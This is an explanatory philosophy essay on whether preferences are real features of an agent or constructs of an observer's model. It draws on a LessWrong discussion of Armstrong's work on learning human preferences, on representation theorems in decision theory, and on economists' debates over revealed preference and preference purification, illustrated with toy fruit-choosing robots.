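# Do preferences belong to the agent or to the observer who models it?

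## What is the dispute about?

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. People ascribe such rankings to almost anything that acts, from shoppers and voters to chess programs. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists infer them from choices in the laboratory, and some computer scientists write programs that estimate a person's goals from their actions. In each case, an outside observer supplies a ranking of outcomes that makes sense of the agent's actions.

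If a man orders tea every morning, "he prefers tea" sounds like a fact about him, much as his height is, and usually nobody asks whose ranking it is. But an observer can often calculate a ranking from the workings of a system that never calculates one itself, and it is then less clear whose ranking it is. Perhaps it belongs to the agent and the observer merely found it, or perhaps it belongs to the observer's model of the agent. If it belongs to the model, though, one can ask what makes some part of the model a preference, and the same question seems to arise again.

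Philosophers call the two sides realists and instrumentalists. Realists about preferences hold that the word "preference" names something in the agent, while instrumentalists hold that it is a tool for describing the agent, to be judged by how useful it is. The dispute has older forms in decision theory, economics and the philosophy of mind. In 2020, it took the form of a question about functions and parameters in the comments on AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Armstrong wanted a way for a machine to learn what people want, and he had sorted the kinds of knowledge that such a machine might have of a person. A commenter doubted that one of these kinds made sense.

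### Two robots and some terms

An *agent* is the system whose preferences are in question, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. An *observer* is whoever models the agent. The agent runs an *algorithm*, a procedure that turns inputs into actions. Its *parameters* are the stored values that determine how the algorithm behaves. A *policy* is the full map from situations to actions, whatever procedure produces it. A *preference function* ranks or scores outcomes. When it is numerical, economists call it a utility function, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains programs by reward) call it a reward function.

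*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines several of these terms precisely. The agent moves through a set of states *S*. In each state it takes an action from a finite set *A*, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A policy π is a function from *S* to *A*. A reward function *R* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every state-action pair. The environment does not include a reward function, so an observer who knows everything about the environment still does not know what the agent wants.

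Armstrong and Mindermann connect *R* with π through a *planner*, a function *p* that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. If *p*(*R*) = π, the planner and the reward function together reproduce what the agent does. For example, suppose a man talks about losing weight and eats the cake. One observer could model him with a reward function that favours thinness and a planner that is bad at resisting cake, while another could use a reward function that favours cake and a fully rational planner. Both pairs yield the same policy.

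People are complicated, so a much simpler example helps. Two robots each stand at a counter where someone puts down two of three possible fruits (apple, banana, cherry), and the robot takes one. Each robot can face only three different offers.

The *table robot* stores one winner for each offer:

| Parameter | Offer | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | apple and banana | apple |
| b | banana and cherry | banana |
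| c | apple and cherry | apple |

When an offer comes, the robot looks up the entry and takes the fruit listed there. The *score robot* stores a number for each fruit: 3 for apple, 2 for banana, 1 for cherry. It compares the two numbers and takes the fruit with the higher one. The robots have the same policy, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the counter for any length of time.

Suppose an onlooker opens the table robot and counts how many entries each fruit wins. Apple wins two, banana one and cherry none, which gives a ranking. The onlooker got this ranking from the robot's parameters by a definite rule *f*, which we call the *derivation*: preferences = *f*(a, b, c). But no part of the robot counts wins. When banana and cherry arrive, it reads entry b and stops. The robot doesn't store the ranking of apple first, banana second and cherry third, which is only in the onlooker's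 notebook.

The onlooker's scores are 2, 1, 0, and the score robot's are 3, 2, 1. Both give the same order because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the preference order. So the onlooker has recovered the score robot's exact order from a robot that ranks nothing.

It is partly luck that the table had an order to recover. Three entries with two possible winners each allow eight different tables. In six of them, one fruit wins twice, another wins once and the third never wins. The other two are cycles. For example, if entry c is changed to cherry, apple beats banana, banana beats cherry, and cherry beats apple. Each fruit then wins once, so *f* returns a three-way tie. No scores could make the score robot behave like this, because apple's score would have to be larger than itself.

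An economist might object that *f* is unnecessary because the table is already a set of preferences. In economics a preference is often just a relation between two options, and the table lists three of those. The objection has some merit. But the three entries are also the robot's whole policy, and if they count as preferences for that reason alone, it is hard to see which lists of a machine's responses would not. A preference function is also supposed to do more than a list of pairs. If all three fruits are on the counter at once, *f* still picks apple, which has the highest win count, while the table has no entry for that case.

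### What an onlooker can know

Armstrong borrows the framework in his post from system identification, the engineering discipline of modeling a system from its measured inputs and outputs. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent's internal workings.

*Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the policy. An onlooker with full black-box access can run the agent in any environment but cannot look inside it. This access is enough for complete black-box knowledge, because the onlooker could in principle find every input-output pair by running the agent. For the fruit robots, three trials would be enough, provided they always respond to a given offer in the same way.

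*White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm. An onlooker with this knowledge can tell the two robots apart, because one contains a look-up and the other a comparison of numbers, but still has not been told what the parts are for. Researchers are in this position with large neural networks. In the Kempner Institute's *A Beautiful Puzzle*, the interpretability researcher Thomas Fel compares a network to a glass box: he and his colleagues can see all the weights and numbers but do not yet know what they mean.

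In a *labelled white box*, the agent's internal parts come with their meanings. Armstrong calls this a "structured white-box", while the commenters spoke of labels. His diagram of such an agent has boxes tagged "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector", with arrows showing which box feeds which. The levels can mix, and Armstrong thinks that people have black-box access to one another together with a little of the labelled kind. For example, an audience that sees a speaker freeze on stage uses ordinary psychology to infer that he is probably afraid.

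Armstrong is interested in how an observer gets from one level to the next. An observer who tries to infer an algorithm from behaviour finds too many candidates. The fruit robots are one example, and anyone can make more by adding parts to an algorithm that don't affect its behaviour. Physics has another example in matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two very different formulations of quantum theory that turned out to be equivalent. Engineers mostly choose among candidate models by purpose. Linear regression is good enough for many rough jobs, but it would be a bad choice for calibrating a sensitive particle detector. Other people choose the simplest algorithm that fits, and Armstrong considers simplicity very effective at this step.

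Going from an algorithm to labels is harder. The *labelling problem* is to determine which parts of a known algorithm, if any, are its beliefs, its preferences and its means of choosing. Someone could remove the labels from Armstrong's diagram and put them back with "beliefs" and "preferences" swapped, and the arrows would still form the same pattern. If a label is only a mark on a box, it could even be "Tuna", as it is in one of Armstrong's figures. Armstrong thinks simplicity does not solve the problem. He relies on his paper with Mindermann, which proves, among other things, that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. An observer who wants sensible labels therefore has to assume something about what preferences are like, for instance that they change much more slowly than beliefs.

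### The exchange in the comments

All this assumes that some part of the agent can be labelled "preferences". The first commenter in the exchange was unsure about the labelled white box because it makes this assumption. The commenter suggested that the model might just have parameters a, b, c, d and so on, with preferences = *f*(a, b, c, d, ...), where the function *f* is not part of the algorithm and only observers run it.

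The table robot fits that description. An observer can label every entry in its table, starting with "winner of apple against banana" on entry a, and the labeled diagram will still contain no ranking.

Armstrong answered with a question: isn't that just a labelled model at another level, in the heads of the onlookers? He did not elaborate, but the thought seems to be that an onlooker who counts wins has in effect drawn a bigger diagram. It contains the robot's table, an arrow to the counting rule, and a box for the result with the tag "preferences" on it. On this view the commenter had moved the labelled white box without getting rid of it. (Whether the onlooker's model then needs an interpreter of its own is a further problem.)

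Another comment generalized the point about heads. The commenter argued that any model is in some onlooker's head, and that a white-box account is always an inference about what is "really" going on. This applies even to the boundaries of black boxes, they said, because someone has to decide, for example, whether the fruit robot includes its power cable. The commenter concluded that since this difficulty affects everything, it poses no special problem for preferences beyond the "normal problems setting up correspondence between map and territory".

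This reply is correct, and it defeats one bad argument. The claim that the counter has four legs is also part of somebody's model, yet nobody concludes that the onlooker decides how many legs it has. So the fact that preferences appear in a model doesn't show that they belong to the modeller. But the reply leaves the original worry largely unanswered. Both robots appear in the onlooker's model, though the score robot has numbers that line up with the ranking and the table robot has nothing similar. The reply applies equally to the counter's legs and to rankings, so it can't explain this difference.

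The first commenter then gave the thread's clearest statement of the worry, using a robot's source code as the example. With a black box, the onlooker gets an impenetrable binary file and can only test what it does. With a white box, the onlooker gets the source and can step through it in a debugger, but random strings replace the names of all the variables, functions and modules. The onlooker can still see that module A calls module B. With a labelled white box, the code comes with well-chosen names. The commenter asked what happens if none of the variables or functions corresponds to preferences. "Preferences" might be a way that people try to interpret the robot, rather than a natural subsystem or anything else the robot's programmer would find useful.

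The table robot's programmer, for example, could write, test and repair it for years without needing a variable for how much it likes bananas.

The commenter wondered whether the question made sense, since if "white box" meant any code with the right behaviour, someone could always write a version that works out preferences and then deletes them. Armstrong confirmed that a white box is the robot's actual code, and on that reading the question does make sense. He had referred to multiple white boxes only because behaviour alone does not reveal which code the robot is running.

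He then conceded that preferences are a way people try to interpret the robot, and added that people interpret each other in the same way. The programmer could label the variables, but another labelling might be clearer or more useful for the onlooker's purposes. He still thought it possible that preferences would prove to be a "natural" abstraction, once people had put some effort into defining what preferences "naturally" are (the quotation marks are his).

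The conceded half agrees with *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another post from the same community, which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. Someone who takes that stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. The post contrasts this with the physical stance, which treats a thing as atoms under physical laws. The physical stance works well for predicting the paths of planets. The intentional stance works better for predicting who will win a game of Go against AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The post then describes a wider *preference stance*, in which the onlooker sees the object as having preferences without assuming that it is any good at satisfying them. On this account the onlooker contributes something, since a stance is something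 an onlooker takes up, but calling it a stance leaves open how much.

The other half, about naturalness, is harder to assess because Armstrong did not define the word in his reply. Another thread under the same post suggests what could support it. A commenter there gave the example of describing a hockey game. If the description separates what the teams are trying to do from the rest of how they play, it needs little change when the teams switch sides for the second period, except that each team now shoots at the other net. The commenter took the usefulness of this abstraction to humans as evidence that it would be useful to an AI too. Armstrong replied that humans have a theory of mind, an innate ability to understand other minds, which makes some ways of dividing up an agent easy for them, and that the same division might not be simple for a system without this ability. He added that it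 still might be, and he thought the question was worth investigating empirically.

### Three things that "belongs to the agent" can mean

The commenters were not always arguing about the same claim. Saying that a preference belongs to the agent may mean that the agent computes the preference and uses it to choose. By this standard, the score robot has its ranking, or at least has numbers in the right order that it uses to choose, and the table robot has no ranking. The first commenter seems to have had this meaning in mind when saying that *f* is not part of the algorithm.

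They may mean something weaker, that the agent's parameters fix what the preference is once somebody has supplied *f*. Both robots satisfy this. Once an onlooker has decided to count wins, the robot's parameters determine the result. The table above yields apple, banana, cherry, and if someone changes entry b to cherry, the same count yields apple, cherry, banana. So the ranking does carry information about the robot. But this condition is very easy to meet. If another onlooker adds up the letters in the three stored words, the robot's parameters fix the answer, 16, just as firmly, and nobody would call 16 a fact about what the robot wants.

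Or they may mean that the agent, rather than the onlooker, settles which *f* is right. Suppose a second onlooker counts losses where the first counted wins. Cherry now scores two, banana one and apple none. By this count, the table robot likes cherries best and always takes the fruit it likes less. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the second onlooker has reversed the reward function and paired it with a planner that picks the worst option, and the pair reproduces the robot's policy exactly.

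The score robot can be reinterpreted in the same way. Its scores of 3, 2 and 1 could be degrees of dislike, and its comparison step could be a fault that makes it choose the fruit it dislikes most. So even if an agent computes a number and uses it in every choice, that does not settle what the number stands for. Almost everyone will find the dislike reading perverse, but realists and instrumentalists who agree on that can still disagree about why. A realist will look for the reason in the robot, while an instrumentalist will look for it in what the onlooker wanted the description for.

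Once these claims are separated, much of the 2020 exchange is less of a disagreement than it looks. The first commenter denied that the agent must compute its preferences, and in the formula preferences = *f*(a, b, c, d, ...) the parameters fix them. Armstrong replied that the computing happens in the onlooker's head, as the commenter had also said. Only the remark about a "natural" abstraction bears on which *f* is right. If there is one natural way to derive an agent's preferences, and counting wins is an instance of it, then the onlooker who counts losses is wrong about the table robot, even though the robot has never counted anything.

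## How can an onlooker work out preferences that the agent never computes?

Counting wins gives the onlooker an order of preference, but it doesn't show how strongly the table robot's choices favour one fruit over another, or what the robot would do if the fruit came with a risk attached. Decision theorists have a better method, which starts from an agent's choices among gambles. If those choices are consistent enough, the onlooker can use them to assign a number to every outcome. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this method its classic form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

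### From gambles to numbers

A *lottery*, in this theory, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent has preferences between lotteries, and in the usual modern statement these preferences must meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
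- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then for some probability it is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with that probability and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C is.

A table robot whose entries form a cycle fails transitivity.

If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher *expected utility*. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + ... A result of this kind is called a *representation theorem* because it gives conditions under which numbers can represent preferences.

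The onlooker can also use the proof to find the numbers. Suppose a third robot, the ticket robot, works at the same counter. Someone offers it two tickets at a time, each a lottery over apple, banana and cherry. The robot has a very long table that lists which ticket to take from each pair or, for some pairs, tells it to toss a coin. The onlooker reads a coin toss as indifference.

The robot takes a sure apple over every other ticket, and any other ticket over a sure cherry. The onlooker therefore gives the apple a utility of 1 and the cherry 0, an arbitrary choice of scale. To find the banana's utility, the onlooker looks up the pairs that offer a sure banana against a gamble between an apple and a cherry. The robot takes the banana when the gamble has a 0.5 chance of an apple, takes the gamble when the chance is 0.7, and tosses a coin when it is 0.6. The banana's utility is therefore 0.6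 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

If the robot's choices satisfy the axioms, the onlooker can predict the rest of the table from that one measurement. Suppose a ticket gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. By independence, the onlooker can replace the banana with the gamble that matches it, a 0.6 chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry. The ticket then gives an apple with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and otherwise a cherry, and its expected utility is also 0.8. The onlooker can reduce any ticket to an apple-or-cherry gamble in this way, and the robot takes whichever ticket then has the higher chance of an apple.

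Multiplying the old utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 11 and 5, which work equally well. The point of indifference is the same, since 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11. The ratio of the gaps is also the same, because the step from banana to apple is two thirds of the step from cherry to banana on both scales. The win counts of 2, 1 and 0 do not have this ratio. They imply that the ticket robot would be indifferent between a banana and a 0.5 chance of an apple, but it takes the banana. An onlooker can therefore rank the fruits correctly and still assign them the wrong utilities.

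The theorem fixes the utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit, only for an onlooker who has already decided to combine them by averaging. Suppose another onlooker squares the utilities and writes down 1, 0.36 and 0. Averaging these numbers directly gives wrong predictions, but every prediction comes out right if the onlooker takes square roots before averaging.

### What the theorem leaves open

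The ticket robot chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, but that doesn't mean it maximises anything. It never multiplies a probability by a utility, and 0.6 appears in its table only in the descriptions of some tickets.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this gives us no reason to think it is one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, receives a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. An onlooker who applied a representation theorem to his preferences would attribute to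 him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

The Holmes case will not persuade someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are only patterns in what a person prefers. On that view, Holmes could not have Moriarty's desires while keeping his own preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on a further assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are related, and they are right that the theorem doesn't supply it. Realists and instrumentalists disagree mainly about whether that assumption is true.

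Meacham and Weisberg think that trying to close the gap by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem yields would make the word useless for its old purposes. A person whose choices break the axioms would have no utilities. The advice to maximise expected utility would also become empty, because anyone who had utilities would already be following it.

The alternative is to make the empirical claim that the utilities derived from a person's choices measure the desires people ordinarily talk about. Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against this. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. An onlooker can always save the theory by supposing that these people get a special satisfaction from a bargain. But Meacham and Weisberg object that if utility includes every impulse, habit and bias, it is "just the residue of preference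 once belief is factored out". It then couldn't help explain why people sometimes fail to do what they want.

### Adding beliefs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but most choices don't. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. He replaced lotteries with *acts*, which assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. For example, an act might yield an apple if it rains tomorrow and a cherry if it stays dry.

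If an agent would rather have an apple-if-rain ticket than an apple-if-dry ticket, with a cherry otherwise in both cases, the onlooker infers that it considers rain more likely. To get a number, the onlooker can use a wheel with a hundred slices, chosen so that the agent doesn't care which slice carries the prize. If the agent is indifferent between an apple if it rains and an apple if the wheel stops on one of seventy slices, its degree of belief in rain is 0.7. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function *p*, and a utility function *u* with a free zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

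*p*(*s*₁)*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + *p*(*s*₂)*u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + ...

where *f*(*s*) is the consequence of act *f* in state *s*.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar derivation in his 1920s essay "Truth and Probability". Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that Ramsey's result must be understood as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. This is a realist reading, because if choices measure a belief as a thermometer measures temperature, the belief existed before anyone offered a bet. Someone who reads the theorem as a definition of belief can accept the whole proof and still deny that the belief existed beforehand.

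### Zynda's argument and two replies

Savage's "exactly one" probability function depends on the same hidden condition as before, that the onlooker uses the expected utility framework, multiplying beliefs by utilities and adding the results. Without that framework, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000).

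In his example, the onlooker multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1. Belief in rain goes from 0.7 to 7.3, and belief in a dry day from 0.3 to 3.7. These can't be probabilities, because they are larger than 1 and add up to 11, while the certainty that it will either rain or stay dry gets 10. But the onlooker can make up for this by changing the rule for combining beliefs with utilities. In each state, the new rule multiplies belief by utility as before and then subtracts the utility once. With the fruit utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the apple-if-rain ticket gets (7.3 × 1 − 1) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 6.3, and a sure banana gets (7.3 × 0.6 − 0.6) + (3.7 × 0.6 − 0.6) = 5.4. Both are nine times their ordinary expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.6. The same holds for every other act, so this onlooker and one who uses ordinary expected utility always predict the same choices.

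Zynda's example is one of many. A more recent draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, collects several and gives general formulas for them. The table below applies some of these formulas to the choice between the rain ticket and a sure banana.

| Belief in rain | Belief in dry | How the onlooker combines beliefs and utilities | Rain ticket | Sure banana |
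| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Multiply and add | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 7.3 | 3.7 | Multiply, subtract the utility once per state, add (Zynda) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 5.01 | 2.00 | Raise each belief to the power of the utility, then multiply | 5.01 | 3.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.09 | Take square roots of the beliefs, as an attitude to risk, then multiply and add | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Multiply and add, but fruit is worth 1.4 times as much in rain and 0.6 times as much on a dry day | 0.7 | 0.6 |

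The rain ticket comes out ahead in every row. In the last row, the onlooker instead supposes that the agent considers rain no more likely than a dry day but enjoys fruit more when it rains.

Zynda responded by counting as real at most what all the rival representations have in common. He argued that they all rank events by likelihood in the same order, and that degree of belief is therefore purely ordinal. On this view, it is a fact that the agent thinks rain more likely than a dry day, but a probability of 0.7 for rain is only part of the onlooker's notation.

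Meacham and Weisberg object that if only the order in which a person ranks events by likelihood is real, nobody can say that the person thinks one event *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident of something than another person is. They note that you would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain the difference in time. When two events seem almost equally likely, a person may also choose between them out of habit, which would not happen if the difference were large.

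This seems a good reply to the ordinal view, but it relies partly on thinking time, which isn't one of the preferences between acts from which Savage's derivation starts. Meacham and Weisberg therefore answer Zynda with evidence that the theorem doesn't use, and an onlooker who knows only what the agent chooses still has no answer to Zynda.

Elliott concedes more to Zynda but remains a realist. He compares degrees of belief to lengths. People normally measure length so that laying two planks end to end adds their numbers, but they could instead record a plank of *m* metres as 10 to the power *m*. A one-metre plank would get 10, a two-metre plank 100, and the two end to end 1,000, so joining planks would multiply their numbers. Physicists would have to rewrite any law that mentions length, such as Hooke's law for springs, but the planks and springs would be no different. The two scales don't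 share addition, yet it would be silly to conclude that adding lengths on the ordinary scale reflects nothing real. Elliott thinks Zynda makes this mistake when he counts as real only what all the representations share.

He then needs a test for when two representations differ only in notation. Roughly, they do if one fixed rule translates every belief function, another independently translates every utility function, and the preferences always come out the same. The first three rows of the table pass, since anyone can convert 0.7 into 7.3 or 5.01 and back without knowing what the agent wants. The last row fails because no fixed rule for utilities turns the apple's 1 into both 1.4 and 0.6. The row with square roots can be read in two ways. If the square root stands for a separate attitude to risk, the row describes a different psychology from the first. But the belief and the risk attitude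 together can also be read as a more detailed account of what the first row records as a single belief, in which case 0.49 is only part of that belief.

For an instrumentalist, all five rows are equivalent because they fit the same preferences. Elliott's test gives the realist a principled reason to disagree, and it makes Zynda's own example much less of a problem for the realist by showing that it is a change of units and format. The test also clarifies the remaining problem, which is that the first and last rows describe agents that want different things, yet no bet of this kind can distinguish them. A realist has to believe that something else could. For a robot that stores 0.7 and 0.3 and multiplies them by utilities, the source code could settle it. The ticket robot, extended with a list of rain tickets, has no such numbers, and it is hard to see what would make one row true of it and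 the other false.

### What economists take the numbers to describe

Economists routinely fit utility functions to people's choices, and they have argued for decades about what these functions describe. In a 1938 paper on consumer behaviour, Paul Samuelson tried to remove the last traces of the concept of utility from the theory. He started from the condition that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not, at other prices, buy the second when she could have afforded the first. Economists came to call this approach *revealed preference*. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a related position in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), which opposed the proposal to test economic theory with evidence about the brain. They argued that economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so findings about it cannot refute them.

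On this view, a utility function summarises an agent's choices. The ticket robot has utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 because those numbers summarise its choices, which is all an economist requires. The robot doesn't need to store the numbers anywhere.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects this. He holds that a person's preferences express her own evaluative judgements about the alternatives, and so are states of mind that help to explain her choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016) also defend what they call mentalism, the view that the preferences and beliefs in economic theories are real phenomena, like electrons in physics.

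Hausman's best-known argument against revealed preference, published in 2000, is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the agent's beliefs. If a woman takes a banana and leaves an apple, she may like bananas better, or she may think the apple is made of wax. An onlooker can't tell which from the choice alone, but could infer her preference if they knew she believed the apple was real, or her belief if they knew she preferred apples.

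Savage derived beliefs and utilities together, but this argument still applies to his derivation. It starts from acts, and to describe an act the onlooker must say what it yields in each state. If the onlooker writes "apple" where the woman expects wax, the derivation will attach the utility to the wrong thing. Even with a correct list of acts, the last row of the table above fits as well as the first, though it has different beliefs and desires. Savage could rule that row out only by assuming that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. That assumption may often be sensible, but it is about the agent's desires, which the derivation was supposed to discover.

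*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) cites Hausman's argument as a reason not to take an agent's preferences as given. In the paper, an onlooker who knows the agent's whole policy tries to explain it by imagining an environment that includes an event counted as success. The environment represents what the agent supposedly believes about its surroundings. The onlooker may attribute this environment to the agent if the agent's policy gives the highest possible probability of succeeding at least once in it.

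McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, there is an environment in which that policy is the only best one. One recipe always works: suppose the agent believes that it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would immediately end all hope of success. The table robot, for instance, takes the apple over the banana because it believes that reaching for the banana would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such attributions will rarely if ever be fruitful, and they acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet offer a way to say which attributions are better. (The planners and reward functions of the previous section raise a similar difficulty.)

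So Hausman is right that choice alone does not reveal preference. A defender of Gul and Pesendorfer could modify their position slightly and let the summary cover choices under different information: the woman takes the banana when nobody has told her anything, and the apple after someone has cut it open in front of her. This is reasonable and accounts for the wax apple. But the summary now includes what she has seen and heard because that affects what she thinks is on the counter, so it functions as a theory of belief even if economists call it something else.

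To claim that a preference is a state of mind is a further step. Francesco Guala, in "Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental" (2019), rejects both the view that preferences are behaviour and the view that they are mental states. He argues that they are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that many different underlying mechanisms can produce them. Similarly, a teacup and an icicle are both fragile, for different physical reasons, even if nobody ever drops them. Likewise, the woman's tendency to take the apple when she believes it is real is a fact about her, whether it comes from a considered judgement, a habit or something else.

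Guala can accept Hausman's point about belief and still deny that preferences must be judgements. His view is also easier to apply to machines, because it doesn't require a robot to contain anything resembling a ranking. The ticket robot's disposition to toss a coin at 0.6 belongs to the robot, but it is unclear how much of the onlooker's description that disposition determines. It determines which ticket the robot takes, but it is equally compatible with an onlooker reading the utilities as degrees of dislike.

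Even if utility is only a summary, it still has to be tested against evidence. Meacham and Weisberg note that people who deny that theoretical terms name real things still expect research to decide which terms are worth using. Expected utility has been a poor description of how people choose under risk compared with newer theories, such as the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

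### When the choices conflict

The derivations above work only for an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and people's often don't. Savage discussed an example of this from the economist Maurice Allais. In the first situation, you choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 0.1 chance of $2,500,000, a 0.89 chance of $500,000 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. In the second, you choose between a 0.11 chance of $500,000 and a 0.1 chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise get nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first situation and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

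No utility function fits both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of *u*, and $2,500,000 a utility of *v*, then the first choice requires *u* > 0.1*v* + 0.89*u*, so 0.11*u* > 0.1*v*. The second requires 0.1*v* > 0.11*u*. The onlooker gets a contradiction, much as with the robot whose table contained a cycle.

Other conflicts come from details that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Some chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more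 likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, even though the time of delivery was the same.

Many behavioural economists respond by treating some of the choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences that a person would have acted on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Hausman calls this *preference purification* and endorsed a version of it in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. It suits his view of preferences as judgements better than Samuelson's view of them as summaries of choices, because a person's choices can conflict with their judgements but not with a summary of those same choices.

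Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that economists proceed as if people were like that, without explaining how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. They don't accuse anyone of believing this literally. Psychologists can explain the mug prices by the greater salience of losses, and calling one price correct adds nothing to the explanation. Even if a person whose valuation doubles has been inconsistent, that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

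Some cases are easy. If two energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, an onlooker can safely assume that customers would rather pay less, and that those who pick the more expensive tariff have made a mistake. The onlooker can rank the tariffs objectively by price, but nobody has a similar ranking for mugs, or for apples and chocolate bars.

Hausman defended purification in a comment, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). (The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "Econ" to mean the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) Both sides discussed the example of Joe, who buys cake in a cafeteria when it is displayed prominently and otherwise buys fruit. Hausman supposed that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. He argued that we can then say Joe really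 prefers fruit, without having to imagine a second agent inside him who weighs everything up.

In their reply, Infante and colleagues tell the story differently. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can stick too rigidly to past resolutions. In front of the mirror he regrets eating the cake, though in the cafeteria he would have regretted not having enough money to buy it. He weighs the same considerations in both places, and his conclusion depends on what he is attending to. An economist who says that Joe's view at the mirror is his true one needs a way to tell which features of his psychology are aims and which are flaws. Asking Joe which view is truly his doesn't help, because his answer may depend on whether he is at the mirror or in the cafeteria.

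Hausman had also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer with a well-known finding called preference reversal. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some kinds of options the two methods produce systematically different rankings.

These are strong criticisms of the general claim that people who choose inconsistently have consistent underlying preferences. But Infante and colleagues conclude only that there is no general reason to expect such preferences, so some people may still have them. Joe, in Hausman's example, steadily regrets choosing the cake and never defends that choice, so he still seems to prefer fruit.

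A defender of purification could also give up the inner agent and define purified preferences as the consistent set that best fits everything a person thinks, feels and does, whether or not anyone reasoned their way to them. The onlooker would then be doing openly what the first onlooker did with the table robot, deriving a ranking that the agent doesn't contain. But several consistent sets may fit a person about equally well. Someone who values a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling becomes consistent if the onlooker corrects either price to match the other, and consistency alone doesn't determine which one to correct.

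## How much of the answer comes from the onlooker?

An onlooker needs some view of how people go wrong to say which price for the mug was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann asked how much an onlooker could find out without one. They assumed that the onlooker has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the agent's policy π, which specifies how the agent would act in every situation. The onlooker then has to split π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R* with *p*(*R*) = π. They proved that knowing the policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

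### Any reward function fits

For the proof, let π be any policy, *R* any reward function, and *p* the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose an onlooker decides that the table robot wants only cherries. The robot never takes one, but the onlooker can attribute this to bad planning by pairing the cherry reward function with a planner that ignores the reward function and follows the table.

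It seems right to object that a planner like this doesn't plan anything. But that is a claim about what planning is, and nobody could learn it from a list of the robot's choices.

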